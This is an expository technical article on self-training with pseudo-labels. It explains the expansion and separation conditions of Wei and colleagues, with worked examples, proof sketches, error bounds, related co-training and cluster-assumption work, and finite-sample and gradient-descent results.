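# Expansion and Separation: When Training on Pseudo-Labels Corrects Them, and Whether Text Meets the Conditions

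## What are expansion and separation, and what problem do they address?

Self-training is a way to train a classifier on unlabeled examples. A teacher model, usually trained on a small labeled dataset, predicts a label for each example in a much larger unlabeled dataset. A student model then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The teacher and student can be two different networks or the same network at two stages of training.

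Some of the pseudo-labels are wrong, and the procedure doesn't identify which ones, yet the student is often more accurate than the teacher. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, based on two properties of the data. Expansion means, roughly, that any small group of examples from a class has many other examples of that class close by. Separation means that examples of different classes are rarely close to each other. If both hold, and the student has to treat similar examples alike, then nearby correct pseudo-labels outweigh most of the wrong ones.

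The same question arises when a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers and then trains on the rewritten versions. Each rewritten answer is a pseudo-label, since nobody has confirmed that it is right. Anyone who expects the trained model to be correct more often than those answers needs a reason why training would correct their errors.

### Why fitting the pseudo-labels is not enough

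A student that agrees with the teacher on every example has the teacher's error rate, whatever its architecture. Ordinary training pushes the student toward this outcome. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory explains why using cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which falls as the model puts more confidence in the target label. Multiplying the teacher's scores by larger and larger numbers moves the confidence toward certainty and the loss toward zero, but leaves the boundary between the classes unchanged.

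Older forms of self-training avoid this by choosing which examples to label. In the classical algorithm described in *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), the current model labels only the examples on which it is most confident, a new model trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until no unlabeled examples remain. Labeling everything in the first pass would reproduce the initial classifier. Selection helps to the extent that the model's mistakes fall near its decision boundary, where its confidence is low. A confident mistake still gets selected, and every later round trains on it.

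Wei and colleagues studied a different remedy, input consistency, which practitioners had already used successfully. It requires the student to give an example and slightly altered copies of it the same label. The alteration may be a small perturbation chosen to change the prediction, or a data augmentation, which is an edit to a picture that should leave its content recognizable. When this requirement conflicts with the pseudo-labels, the student has to depart from some of them. Whether it departs from the wrong ones or the right ones depends on how the data are distributed.

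### What unlabeled data can contribute

Some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because knowing where the examples lie does not by itself determine which of them are positive. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) compared a learner that sees only labeled examples with one that also has complete knowledge of how the unlabeled examples are distributed, which no real learner has. For simple rules on the real line (a threshold, or a union of intervals) and a smooth distribution, this knowledge reduces the number of labeled examples needed by at most a constant factor, for example 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for other rules and distributions.

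One common response is to assume that classes form clusters, so the boundary should run where examples are sparse. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this can go wrong even with simple data. In one case, the negative examples follow a bell curve centered at 0 and the positive ones a bell curve centered at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best dividing point is 1, but the two curves add up to a single hump that peaks there, so a method that looks for the sparsest point moves away from the best boundary. In another case, the second curve is wider and centered at 4. The sparsest point then lies between the two classes, but dividing the data there gives an error of about 0.21, compared with 0.17 at the best dividing point.

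Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, noted apparent contradictions between some attempts to characterize when unlabeled data help. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, wrote that these conditions were still not fully understood.

The negative result does not rule out expansion and separation, because both assumptions refer to the true classes and so connect the labels to how the examples are arranged. This is also their weakness, because checking them requires the true labels, which people who use self-training lack.

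### The definitions

Wei and colleagues assume that each example x, drawn from a distribution P, belongs to exactly one of K classes, given by its true label G⋆(x). Pᵢ is the distribution of examples within class i, so Pᵢ(V) is the share of class i that falls in the set V.

The first ingredient is the set of permitted alterations of an example. Let 𝒯 be a collection of data augmentations and r a small distance. The transformation set of x is

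B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some T in 𝒯 },

that is, everything within distance r of some augmented version of x. The radius is much smaller than the typical length of x (thinking of x as a vector of pixel values, say), so B(x) itself has only a minute probability.

Two examples are neighbors when their transformation sets overlap:

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have a point in common }.

Two examples are neighbors if both could be altered into the same third input, even if neither is an alteration of the other. Without any augmentation, B(x) is a ball of radius r, and the neighbors of x are the examples within 2r of it. The neighborhood N(V) of a set V is the union of the neighborhoods of its members.

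A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{ c · Pᵢ(V), 1 }.

The number a is the largest set size the condition covers, and c is the factor by which each such set must grow when its neighbors are added. Every example is its own neighbor, so c = 1 holds for any data, and only values above 1 constrain the data. The minimum with 1 is needed because a set cannot grow beyond the whole class. The condition is demanding because it must hold for *every* set up to size a, including the one that grows least.

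The consistency loss of a classifier G measures how often an alteration changes its answer:

R(G) = the share of examples x for which some x′ in B(x) has G(x′) ≠ G(x).

An example counts toward R(G) if even one permitted alteration changes G's prediction. The data have separation error μ if R(G⋆) ≤ μ, which means that at most a share μ of examples have a permitted alteration with a different true label. A perfectly accurate student would therefore have inconsistency of at most μ. Wei and colleagues expect μ to be very small, for instance shrinking as an inverse power of the dimension.

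The bell curves at 0 and 2 show how the condition rules out data with many examples near the boundary between classes. Suppose the true label at each point is the most likely one, which puts the boundary at 1, and r is a quarter of a standard deviation. About 12 percent of the examples then lie within r of the boundary, so μ is at least that large.

Both assumptions depend on the choice of B. Wider alterations enlarge the neighborhoods, which strengthens expansion by raising c, but they also bring examples of different classes within reach of each other, which weakens separation by raising μ. The Stanford AI Lab post uses this tradeoff to explain why strong augmentation works so well in FixMatch and Noisy Student, two self-training methods for images, and warns that augmentation beyond some strength would destroy the separation.

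### A class of ten points

To see what the two assumptions do, suppose the dog class consists of ten equally likely pictures. The teacher has labeled eight "dog" and two "cat". Suppose also that the student must be perfectly consistent, and that training selects the consistent labeling that disagrees with the fewest pseudo-labels.

If x and x′ are neighbors, some input z lies in both of their transformation sets. A perfectly consistent student gives z the same label as both x and x′, so x and x′ must share a label. This holds for every pair of neighbors, so any two pictures linked by a chain of neighbors must also share a label, however different they look.

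If the ten pictures are all linked, the student must give one label to the whole class. It chooses "dog" because that disagrees with the fewest pseudo-labels, two compared with eight for "cat", and this corrects both errors. The student has seen no true label for any of these pictures. It fits its training targets worse than a copy of the teacher would, and is more accurate for exactly that reason. But the student adopts the majority label even when it is wrong. If six pictures were wrongly labeled "cat" instead of two, the student would also mislabel the other four. The theorem built on these assumptions therefore also assumes that the teacher is already fairly accurate within each class.

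If the two mislabeled pictures are instead neighbors only of each other, the student can call the eight linked pictures "dog" and the other two "cat". This labeling is perfectly consistent and agrees with every pseudo-label, so it incurs no penalty and the errors stay. The set V of the two mislabeled pictures does not expand, because V and its neighborhood both have probability 0.2. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that real data may look like this when a broad class is a union of subclasses with few links between them. If the teacher mislabels one whole subclass, enforcing consistency preserves the mistake.

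A link to another class causes a different problem. Suppose we add ten cat pictures, linked among themselves and all correctly labeled, and one of them is a neighbor of a dog picture. All twenty pictures are now connected, so a fully consistent student must give them a single label and get one of the two classes entirely wrong. "Dog" disagrees with twelve pseudo-labels and "cat" with eight, so the student picks "cat" and misclassifies all ten dogs, compared with the teacher's two errors.

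A single stray link can do this much harm only because the example requires perfect consistency. If inconsistency is penalized rather than forbidden, the student can be inconsistent on that one pair and keep dogs and cats apart. The theory therefore uses a penalty on the consistency loss, and a small μ is tolerable.

The theory requires expansion, not merely linked classes, because the student is penalized for inconsistency but not forbidden it. Suppose the ten dog pictures form a line, each a neighbor only of the pictures next to it, with the two wrong labels at one end. The student can break the line between the second and third pictures and keep both errors. It is then inconsistent on as few as one picture in ten, because it can give the alteration shared by those two pictures the label of either one. This class is linked, but only weakly at every point. The five pictures at one end have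 a neighborhood of six, so c is only 1.2 for sets of up to half the class. If every dog picture were a neighbor of every other, any set would reach the whole class. Expansion measures where a class falls between these extremes.

### Gaussian classes and curved ones

Wei and colleagues give two families of distributions that satisfy expansion. The simpler one is a mixture of Gaussians with fewer classes than dimensions. Class i is a Gaussian in d dimensions with center τᵢ and standard deviation 1/√d in every direction. The transformation set B(x) includes no augmentations, only the ball of radius 1/(2√d) around x, and each class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion.

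Neighbors are examples within twice the radius, so a neighborhood reaches 1/√d, which is one standard deviation along any single direction. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces (all points on one side of a flat cut) grow least among sets of equal probability when one adds everything within a fixed distance, so the proof only needs to check half-spaces. A half-space that contains half the class grows until its edge lies one standard deviation past the center, and it then contains 84 percent of the class, a factor of about 1.68. Smaller half-spaces grow by larger factors, such as from 16 to 50 percent, a factor above 3. Every set up to half the class therefore expands by a factor of at least 1.5. Without the doubled radius, the reach would be only half a standard deviation, and the first half-space would grow from 50 to 69 percent, a factor below 1.5.

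Separation requires the centers to be at least on the order of √(log d)/√d apart. An example then comes near the border only if it falls some multiple of √(log d) standard deviations toward another center. The probability of that falls as a power of d, so the separation error is small. The required distance is close to the minimum possible, because below the order of 1/√d the clouds overlap so much that no method could recover them. The theory assumes one true label per example, but Gaussian clouds always overlap a little. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the most likely label at each point as the true one, which changes the bounds only slightly.

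A larger radius increases expansion. At three times the radius, the classes satisfy (0.16, 6)-expansion, which has a larger growth factor but covers a smaller range of sets. This is the version that the theorem about correcting pseudo-labels can use.

Round clouds model photographs poorly, and earlier analyses of self-training mostly covered only linear models and data that were Gaussian or nearly so. The second family allows more complex data by giving each class its own generator Qᵢ, a function that takes a point z from a d-dimensional Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1/√d and returns an example x = Qᵢ(z) in a higher-dimensional space. Each class is thus a bent and stretched copy of a Gaussian cloud, lying on a curved surface. The only restriction is that the generator is κ-bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches or shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of at most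 κ.

With balls of radius κ/(2√d), these classes also satisfy (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Two latent points within 1/√d of each other produce examples within κ/√d, which is the reach of a neighborhood at this radius, so the expansion of the Gaussian cloud carries over to its image. The example is informative only if the radius is small compared with the data. The examples have length at least on the order of 1/κ, so this holds when κ is much smaller than the fourth root of d. In a latent space of 10,000 dimensions, κ would have to be much smaller than 10, which still allows a moderate amount of bending.

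The second family establishes only expansion. It does not show that the curved surfaces of two classes are far apart, or that real classes arise from generators of this kind.

### Population and sample

All of these definitions concern the population, the full distribution from which examples come. They would fail on any training set of realistic size. In the Gaussian mixture with d = 10,000, neighbors are examples within 0.01 of each other, but two random examples from the same class are about 1.41 apart. A graph joining neighboring training examples would therefore have no edges, and no set of training examples would have neighbors in the sample outside itself. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the chance that two independent draws are neighbors is exponentially small in the dimension.

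The training procedure compares each example only with altered versions of itself, which it can generate at will, so it does not need neighbors in the sample. The theory does require that a network with low consistency loss on the training examples also have low consistency loss on the population, where the chains of neighbors exist. This is the same generalization question that arises for accuracy in supervised learning, and Wei and colleagues answer it with existing bounds for neural networks. The required number of unlabeled examples is polynomial in the dimension if some network can separate the true classes with a wide margin, meaning that small disturbances to its layers do not change its predictions. A method that passes labels between nearby training examples needs those neighbors to be in the data, and the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the dimension.

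The mixture also shows how much expansion differs from the usual idea of a cluster, in which members of a class are closer to each other than to outsiders. At d = 10,000, the required distance between centers is about 0.03, up to an unspecified constant. If it were exactly 0.03, two examples from different classes would be 1.4145 apart on average and two from the same class 1.4142. The distance between random pairs varies by about 0.01, so no procedure that sorts pairs by distance could find the classes. Expansion requires only that each class be connected by very short steps, and separation only that such steps rarely lead out of the class. Distances across a class may be much greater than the distance between classes.

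### Where the idea comes from

The two conditions are related to the cluster assumption, which the literature credits to Seeger. Rigollet gave it a probabilistic form in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. Ben-David and colleagues summarize his model as assuming that, once any thin ribbons are removed, all points in a connected region where the data are denser than a fixed level have the same best label. They call this assumption quite strong, but calculate that it reduces the number of labeled examples needed by at most a factor on the order of the dimension. The analyses in this tradition relied on methods that in effect reconstruct the data distribution, and those methods need exponentially many unlabeled examples.

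A second line of work involves co-training. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered examples that come in two views, each enough to determine the label. When classifying university web pages, for example, one view is the text of the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. A classifier that has learned that links reading "my advisor" tend to lead to faculty pages can label those pages to train a classifier that uses the page text. The page classifier can then label pages to train the link classifier.

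Blum and Mitchell also represented the two views as a graph, which later work built on. Every possible first view is a node on the left, every possible second view is a node on the right, and an edge connects each pair that can occur together. If both views determine the label, everything in a connected component must share a label, so one labeled example is enough to label the whole component. They noticed that Yarowsky's earlier method for distinguishing a word's senses fits the same scheme. All occurrences of "plant" in one document usually have the same meaning, either factory or living thing, so sharing a document links occurrences, and similar surrounding words link them across documents.

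To prove that co-training works in large spaces, Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are independent once the label is fixed. Few real data sets satisfy this. *Co-Training and Expansion*, by Balcan, Blum and Yang, replaces this assumption with a much weaker one called ε-expansion. If each of the two classifiers is confident about some set of positive examples, the condition requires the probability that exactly one is confident about an example to be at least ε times the probability that both are or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller. If the condition fails, co-training may stall, since there may be no examples that one classifier can label for the other. Under independence, a single round of training would be enough to extend a small confident set in one view to nearly all of the other view. Under ε-expansion, the confident set may grow by only a modest factor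 each time, which explains why practical co-training proceeds in rounds.

One of their examples shows how weak the condition is. Each view is a point in a d-dimensional box, and the second view is the same as the first except for one randomly chosen coordinate, which is resampled. The two views are nearly identical, about as far from independent as they could be, yet the distribution still expands, with ε on the order of 1/d.

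Both notions of expansion derive from the Cheeger constant, which measures bottlenecks. For a graph, it is the smallest ratio of the number of edges leaving a set of vertices to the size of the set, taken over all sets with at most half the vertices. The constant is small when two crowded regions are joined by one narrow passage. A version for continuous distributions gives a lower bound on c in Wei and colleagues' definition. If a point's neighbors are all the points within distance r of it, and η is the Cheeger constant of the class, then c is at least e^(ηr).

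If an example and a randomly chosen neighbor are treated as two views, the condition of Wei and colleagues is conceptually the same as that of Balcan and colleagues, but the two papers treat errors differently. The main theorem of Balcan and colleagues requires learners that are never "confident but wrong", so every label passed from one view to the other is correct. For the case where some labels are wrong, they gave only a heuristic calculation. In that calculation, the share of positive examples in the confident set grows exponentially at first while the set's purity declines slowly. Once the set contains most of the positives, its purity begins to drop fast. Wrong labels spread along the same links as correct ones. Wei and colleagues let the teacher be wrong from the start and train the student on all of its labels, using the consistency penalty to distinguish correct labels from incorrect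 ones.

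## Why do the two assumptions make training correct wrong labels?

Wei and colleagues prove that, if the data expand and separate, a penalty for inconsistency gives the student a higher loss for keeping many wrong pseudo-labels than for correcting them.

### The assumption, the objective and the bound

Let M be the error set and e its probability, which is the teacher's error rate. Let a be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any one class. The theorem assumes that a is below 1/3 and that every class satisfies (a, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. Any set that fills at most a share a of its class therefore has a neighborhood more than three times its size. The bound uses c = min{c̄, 1/a}, because a set that fills a share a of its class can grow by a factor of at most 1/a.

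The limit of 1/3 applies to each class separately, although the informal version in the Stanford AI Lab post states it for the overall error. A teacher with 90 percent accuracy overall that mislabels 40 percent of one class doesn't qualify. A teacher that leaves many examples unlabeled doesn't qualify either. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that adapting the theorem to such a teacher means counting every unlabeled example as an error, so the teacher has to label at least two-thirds of the data. The teacher can be trained in any way, even on a different kind of data, as long as its errors on the new data stay below the limit.

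Write D(G) for the share of examples on which a student G disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and R(G) for its consistency loss, as before. The objective is

L(G) = (c+1)/(c−1) · D(G) + 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − e.

The last term is the same for every student, so it has no influence on which one minimizes L. Its purpose is to make the value of L a bound on the error. Lemma 4.2 of the paper states that Err(G) ≤ L(G) for every classifier G, where Err(G) is the error on the true labels. Theorem 4.3 states that any minimizer Ĝ satisfies

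Err(Ĝ) ≤ 2/(c−1) · e + 2c/(c−1) · μ.

The theorem follows from the lemma when we evaluate the objective at the true classifier G⋆. G⋆ disagrees with the pseudo-labels exactly on the error set, so D(G⋆) = e, and separation gives R(G⋆) ≤ μ. Therefore L(G⋆) is at most (c+1)/(c−1) · e + 2c/(c−1) · μ − e, which simplifies to the right-hand side of the theorem. The minimizer's value of L is at most L(G⋆), and by the lemma its error is at most its value of L. The student doesn't have to find G⋆ or even the exact minimum. If training ends with a value of L that is ε above L(G⋆), the bound is ε higher.

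In practice nobody knows c, but a rough estimate is enough to choose the weights. Only their ratio affects which student training selects, and that ratio, 2c/(c+1), rises from 1.5 at c = 3 toward 2 as c grows. An underestimate of c is also safe, since a class that expands by a factor of 5 also expands by a factor of 4.

The lemma shows why a copy of the teacher is no longer the best student. A copy has D(G) = 0 and error e, so the lemma gives e ≤ 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − e, or R(G) ≥ (c−1)/c · e. With c = 5 and a teacher error of 10 percent, the teacher must be inconsistent on at least 8 percent of examples. The copy's L is then at least 10 percent, while the true classifier's is at most 6.25 percent if μ is 0.5 percent. Under these assumptions, a teacher that is often wrong must also be inconsistent, and this inconsistency can be measured without true labels.

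### Why keeping a wrong label is expensive

Wei and colleagues first sketch the proof of the lemma for a student that is perfectly consistent (R(G) = 0) and disagrees with the pseudo-labels as often as the true classifier does (D(G) = e).

Take 1,000 examples, of which the teacher mislabels 100, and let c = 5. Suppose the student is also wrong on 40 of those 100. By expansion, these 40 examples have a neighborhood of at least 200 examples within their own classes. At most 100 of these neighbors are teacher errors, so at least 100 have correct pseudo-labels. A consistent student gives each of them the same label as a neighbor among the 40 mistakes, and that label is wrong for both because they belong to the same class. The student therefore disagrees with at least 100 correct pseudo-labels, as well as with the 60 incorrect ones it fixed. That makes at least 160 disagreements, but this student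 is supposed to have 100.

In general, let V be the set of examples that both teacher and student get wrong. The proof has four steps.

1. The same-class neighborhood of V has probability at least c · P(V). Removing the error set leaves at least c · P(V) − e. If P(V) is greater than e/(c−1), then (c−1) · P(V) is greater than e, and what remains is larger than P(V).
2. Every example that remains has a correct pseudo-label and a neighbor in V. Consistency forces the student to mislabel it, so the student disagrees with its pseudo-label.
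3. The student also disagrees with the pseudo-labels on the part of M outside V, because there the student is right and the teacher wrong. This adds e − P(V). The total disagreement is then greater than P(V) + e − P(V) = e, which contradicts D(G) = e. So P(V) is at most e/(c−1).
4. The student may also make new mistakes on examples that the teacher labeled correctly. Each one is a disagreement, on top of the e − P(V) disagreements inside M. Since the total is e, the new mistakes have probability at most P(V), which is again at most e/(c−1).

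Together, the kept errors and the new ones are at most 2e/(c−1), the first term of the theorem. In the example, the student can keep at most 25 errors and add at most 25, so its error is at most 5 percent.

The requirement that c be above 3 comes from step 4. The errors that the student keeps already fall below e once c is above 2. But each kept error may come with a new one, so the factor of 2 in the bound requires c − 1 to be above 2. Wei and colleagues say the stronger requirement allows for pseudo-label mistakes that mislead the student in the worst possible way.

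### Inconsistent students and additive expansion

A real student is inconsistent on some examples, which can let it keep errors, as in the line of ten pictures. The full proof therefore includes a penalty for inconsistency as well as disagreement.

It also replaces the expansion condition with a weaker one. The data satisfy (q, α)-additive expansion on the error set M if every subset V of M with probability above q has same-class neighbors outside M with total probability above P(V) + α. This requires only that V's correctly labeled neighbors have more total probability than V itself, by a margin of α, and it doesn't apply to subsets with probability q or less.

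Theorem A.2 assumes additive expansion and a student for which the share of examples that are inconsistent, or disagree with their pseudo-label, or both, is at most e + α. It concludes that

Err(G) ≤ 2(q + R(G)) + D(G) − e.

The proof follows the four steps above. Let V now contain only the shared mistakes on which the student is consistent. Each same-class neighbor of V outside M is either inconsistent or mislabeled by the student, so it counts toward the limit of e + α. The rest of M also counts, since each example there is either inconsistent or corrected. If P(V) were above q, the total would exceed P(V) + α + e − P(V) = e + α, which the assumption rules out. So P(V) is at most q. The same count as in step 4 limits the new mistakes to q + R(G) + D(G) − e. Adding these two limits, and counting every inconsistent example as a possible error, gives the bound.

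Lemma 4.2 follows once we choose q and α for each class. If the class expands by a factor c, then by the calculation in step 1 it satisfies additive expansion with q = βe/(c−1) and α = (β−1)e, for any β above 0 and up to c − 1, where e is now the error rate within that class. Choosing β so that βe = D(G) + R(G) makes the student meet the limit exactly. Substituting q = (D(G) + R(G))/(c−1) into Theorem A.2 then gives the objective's coefficients, (c+1)/(c−1) and 2c/(c−1). If D(G) + R(G) is too large for any allowed β, the lemma still holds because Err(G) is never more than D(G) + e. Averaging over the classes completes the proof.

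Additive expansion can hold despite isolated mistakes that break the original definition. Under the original definition, even a tiny pocket of mislabeled examples with no outside neighbors brings c down to 1, and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose a teacher has an error of 10 percent, and such a pocket contains 1 percent of all examples. Suppose also that every subset of the other errors has at least three times its own probability in correctly labeled same-class neighbors. The pocket plus a further 0.5 percent then has as many outside neighbors as members, 1.5 percent of each, and any larger set has more neighbors than members. Additive expansion therefore holds with q = 1.5 percent and α = 0. A fully consistent student that disagrees with no more than 10 percent of the pseudo-labels then has an error of at most 3 percent, though the pocket may stay mislabeled.

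### How much better the student has to be

If c = 5, the teacher's error is 10 percent and μ is 0.5 percent, then the first term of the bound is 2/4 of 10 percent, or 5 percent. The second term is 10/4 of 0.5 percent, or 1.25 percent, so the student's error is at most 6.25 percent.

At c = 3 the bound would be e + 3μ, which is never better than the teacher. For larger c, it is below e only if

μ < (c−3)/(2c) · e.

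With c = 5, the right-hand side is a fifth of the teacher's error, or 2 percent here. Even with unlimited expansion, the right-hand side stays below half the teacher's error. So a more accurate teacher needs cleaner separation. If the teacher's error is 1 percent and c = 5, μ must be below 0.2 percent. The table shows how the bound changes with c for a teacher error of 10 percent.

| Expansion factor c | Bound on the student's error when μ = 0.5% | μ at which the bound equals the teacher's error |
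|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 1.25% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.5% |

The last row is the best possible case for this teacher. c can't exceed 1/a, and a, the teacher's error on its worst class, is at least 10 percent, so c is at most 10. Uneven errors lower this limit. If the overall error is still 10 percent but the teacher mislabels 30 percent of one class, c is at most 3.33, and the bound at μ = 0.5 percent is 10 percent, the same as the teacher's overall error. The guarantee therefore depends more on the teacher's error on its worst class than on its average error.

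These figures are upper limits, so a bound of 11.5 percent means the theorem can't rule out that the student is worse than the teacher, not that the student is worse. To justify training with the theorem, one has to show that μ is below the break-even value. This requires estimating how often a permitted alteration changes the true label, and the tolerable rate is a fraction of the teacher's own error.

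### Repeated rounds

If a student's error is lower than its teacher's, it can serve as the teacher for another student. With the same c and μ in every round, the theorem gives

next error ≤ 2/(c−1) · current error + 2c/(c−1) · μ.

For c = 5 and μ = 0.5 percent, each round halves the current bound and adds 1.25 percentage points. Starting from 10 percent, the bounds are 6.25, 4.4 and 3.4 percent, and they approach the value at which a further round changes nothing. Setting the next error equal to the current one gives this floor:

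2cμ/(c−3).

The floor here is 2.5 percent, five times the separation error μ. The multiple grows as c approaches 3, reaching eight at c = 4 and 32 at c = 3.2. Repetition removes the dependence on the first teacher's errors, but the final error still depends on the examples that the permitted alterations carry across a class boundary.

The calculation assumes that four conditions hold in each round. Every class must still have an error below 1/3, and sets up to the size of the worst class's error must still expand by a factor of c. This expansion condition carries over if no class gets worse, because it covers all sets up to a given size, including the new error set. Additive expansion doesn't carry over, because it concerns subsets of one particular error set, and the new student has a different one. The examples and the permitted alterations must also keep the same distribution, or else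 c and μ change. Finally, each new student must minimize the objective with the new pseudo-labels.

The theorem bounds only the average error, which can fall even as the error on one class rises. With a hundred equally common classes, a student can be wrong on every example of one class and still have an overall error of 1 percent. When that student becomes the teacher for the next round, it would violate the assumption.

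With exact minimization, a second round is unnecessary. The paper's proof subtracts the whole error set from the neighborhood of the shared mistakes, as if every example in the error set could be a harmless neighbor. In the example with 40 kept errors, this allows up to 100 of the 200 neighbors to lie in the error set. But a consistent student also mislabels any neighbors in the error set, so they are already among the 40, and at least 160 neighbors lie outside the error set.

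To apply this to any student, let s be the share of examples that the student and teacher both get wrong and on which the student is consistent, u the share of consistent examples that only the student gets wrong, and r the share on which it is inconsistent. Every same-class neighbor of a shared mistake falls into one of these three groups, so c · s ≤ s + u + r. The student's disagreement is at least e − s − r + u. A minimizer scores no worse on the objective than G⋆, and this gives

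(c+1)(u − s) + (c−1) · r ≤ 2cμ.

Replacing s by its upper limit (u + r)/(c−1) gives u + r ≤ 2(c−1)μ/(c−3). The total error s + u + r is then at most 2cμ/(c−3), which is the floor for repeated rounds. One exact minimization reaches this floor, whatever the first teacher's error, as long as the assumption holds. If μ is 0, the student makes no mistakes, as in the class of ten linked pictures. The break-even value of μ stays the same, because this bound is below e under the same condition as before. If repeated rounds help in practice, it must be for a reason this argument doesn't cover, such as training coming closer to the minimum when the labels are cleaner.

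### Learning the classes without pseudo-labels

c must be above 3 when the student fits pseudo-labels, because they may be wrong. Theorem 3.6 doesn't use pseudo-labels and requires only that c be above 1. The student minimizes R(G) alone, but must assign each of the K labels to a share of the examples greater than max{2/(c−1), 2} · R(G). Without this constraint, a student could be perfectly consistent, and so minimize R(G), by giving every example the same label.

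The theorem assumes that sets of up to half a class expand by a factor c, and that the smallest true class is larger than max{2/(c−1), 2} · μ. Any minimizer then recovers the true classes with an error of at most

max{c/(c−1), 2} · μ.

The error is counted after matching the student's labels to the true classes in the way that gives the lowest error, because unlabeled data doesn't determine which group is called "dog". For the Gaussian classes with c = 1.5, the bound is 3μ, or 1.5 percent if μ is 0.5 percent.

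The proof again uses the fact that splitting a class between labels creates inconsistent examples along the border. Suppose that the student splits a true class between two labels, and consider the consistent examples in the smaller part. Their neighbors in the rest of the class have a different label but share an altered version with them, so those neighbors must be inconsistent. By expansion, if the consistent examples have probability p, their inconsistent neighbors have probability at least (c−1) · p, or p if c is 2 or more. The misplaced consistent examples therefore total at most max{1/(c−1), 1} · R(G), and adding the inconsistent examples raises the bound to max{c/(c−1), 2} · R(G). The size constraint ensures that each label covers the majority of exactly one true class, so labels can be matched to classes. The true classifier satisfies this constraint and has a consistency loss of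 at most μ, so the minimizer's loss is also at most μ.

The bound has no term for the teacher's error and requires much less growth than Theorem 4.3. But it requires growth from sets of up to half of each class, while Theorem 4.3 requires it only from sets up to the size of the teacher's errors. This matters if a class consists of several unlinked subclasses. Suppose poodles have no neighbors among other dogs. A student without pseudo-labels could give poodles one label, all other dogs a second, and cats and birds together a third. It would be perfectly consistent and use all three labels, but be badly wrong. Pseudo-labels prevent this if the teacher makes few enough mistakes. If it mislabels at most 10 percent of dogs, only sets up to that size have to expand, and they can grow more than threefold as long as each unlinked subclass holds more than 30 percent of the class. Smaller subclasses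 break the assumption, because a set of mistakes could fill too much of one to grow that much.

### From the population to a training set

The theorems so far concern the whole population, while a student trains on n unlabeled examples. Lang and colleagues describe the usual solution as modular. First, assumptions about the data relate the error on true labels to quantities that the student can minimize. Then an existing generalization bound, which has almost nothing to do with pseudo-labels, relates the population values of those quantities to their values on the training set.

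Wei and colleagues use a bound based on the all-layer margin. They consider adding a small disturbance to the output of every layer of a network at once, with each disturbance measured relative to the size of that layer's input. The all-layer margin of an example is the smallest total disturbance that stops the network from predicting a given label, and it is zero if the network doesn't already predict that label. To measure consistency, they take the smallest margin over all permitted alterations of the example, using the label that the network gives the unaltered version. This smallest margin is zero if the network is inconsistent on the example.

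Theorem 3.7 states that with high probability, for every threshold t above 0,

R(G) ≤ (share of training examples with such a margin of at most t) + Õ( Σᵢ √w · ‖Wᵢ‖ / (t√n) ) + a smaller term,

where w is the largest width of any hidden layer, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of the i-th weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is a property of the training set. The second is the allowance for not having seen the whole population. Four times as many examples halve it, and so does a threshold twice as high, although more examples may then fall below the threshold. The bound holds for all networks of the given form at the same time, so it covers whichever one training produces.

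A similar bound holds for D(G). Substituting both bounds into Lemma 4.2 gives the finite-sample version of the result, in which the weights (c+1)/(c−1) and 2c/(c−1) multiply shares of the training set instead of the population. A weaker expansion factor doesn't increase these weights much, since at c = 3 they are 2 and 3. The result still depends on c and the teacher's true error e, so unlabeled data alone aren't enough to compute it.

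A network could memorize its training examples and their altered versions but be inconsistent everywhere else. Its loss on the training set would be low, but its margins would tend to be small or its weights large, and the bound would then give no useful guarantee.

### Whether training finds such a student

Theorem 4.3 describes the minimizer of L but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. D(G) and R(G) count examples, so a small change in the weights usually leaves both unchanged, and they provide no useful gradient. Training therefore uses smooth substitutes, such as cross-entropy, but a low value of the substitute doesn't guarantee a low value of L. R(G) also depends on every permitted alteration of an example, and training can try only some of them. A student that passes those tests may be consistent on average without meeting the theorem's stricter standard.

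In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for gradient descent itself in a much simpler setting. They train a linear classifier on two equally common classes, centered at opposite points and spread symmetrically around their centers. At each step, the procedure labels a fresh batch of examples with the current classifier, takes one gradient step on those labels, and rescales the weights to length 1. If the first classifier's error is below a fixed constant, the procedure comes within ε of the best possible error using on the order of d/ε² unlabeled examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension. When the classes are far enough apart, a number of labeled examples proportional to d is enough to train the first classifier.

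This procedure has no consistency term. Rescaling prevents the model from lowering the loss by multiplying all its scores, so the loss can fall only if the boundary turns so that the examples lie farther from it. For two symmetric classes with a boundary through the midpoint, turning it this way leads to the best classifier. A deep network can move its boundary in many other ways, with no comparable guarantee that they lead to the true classes. The proof also requires a very low initial error, which works out to below 0.1 percent for Gaussian classes and the usual logistic loss, compared with the limit of 1/3 in Theorem 4.3. That figure probably reflects the proof technique more than the conditions under which the procedure works.

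Theorem 4.3 also does not support training on pseudo-labels without a consistency term, because a student could then minimize the objective by copying the teacher. Lemma 4.2 still applies to a student trained this way, but it is informative only if the student is consistent for some other reason, such as its architecture or earlier training. That consistency has to be measured, because the labels alone do not produce it.

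## Does the result hold for students that are only consistent on average?

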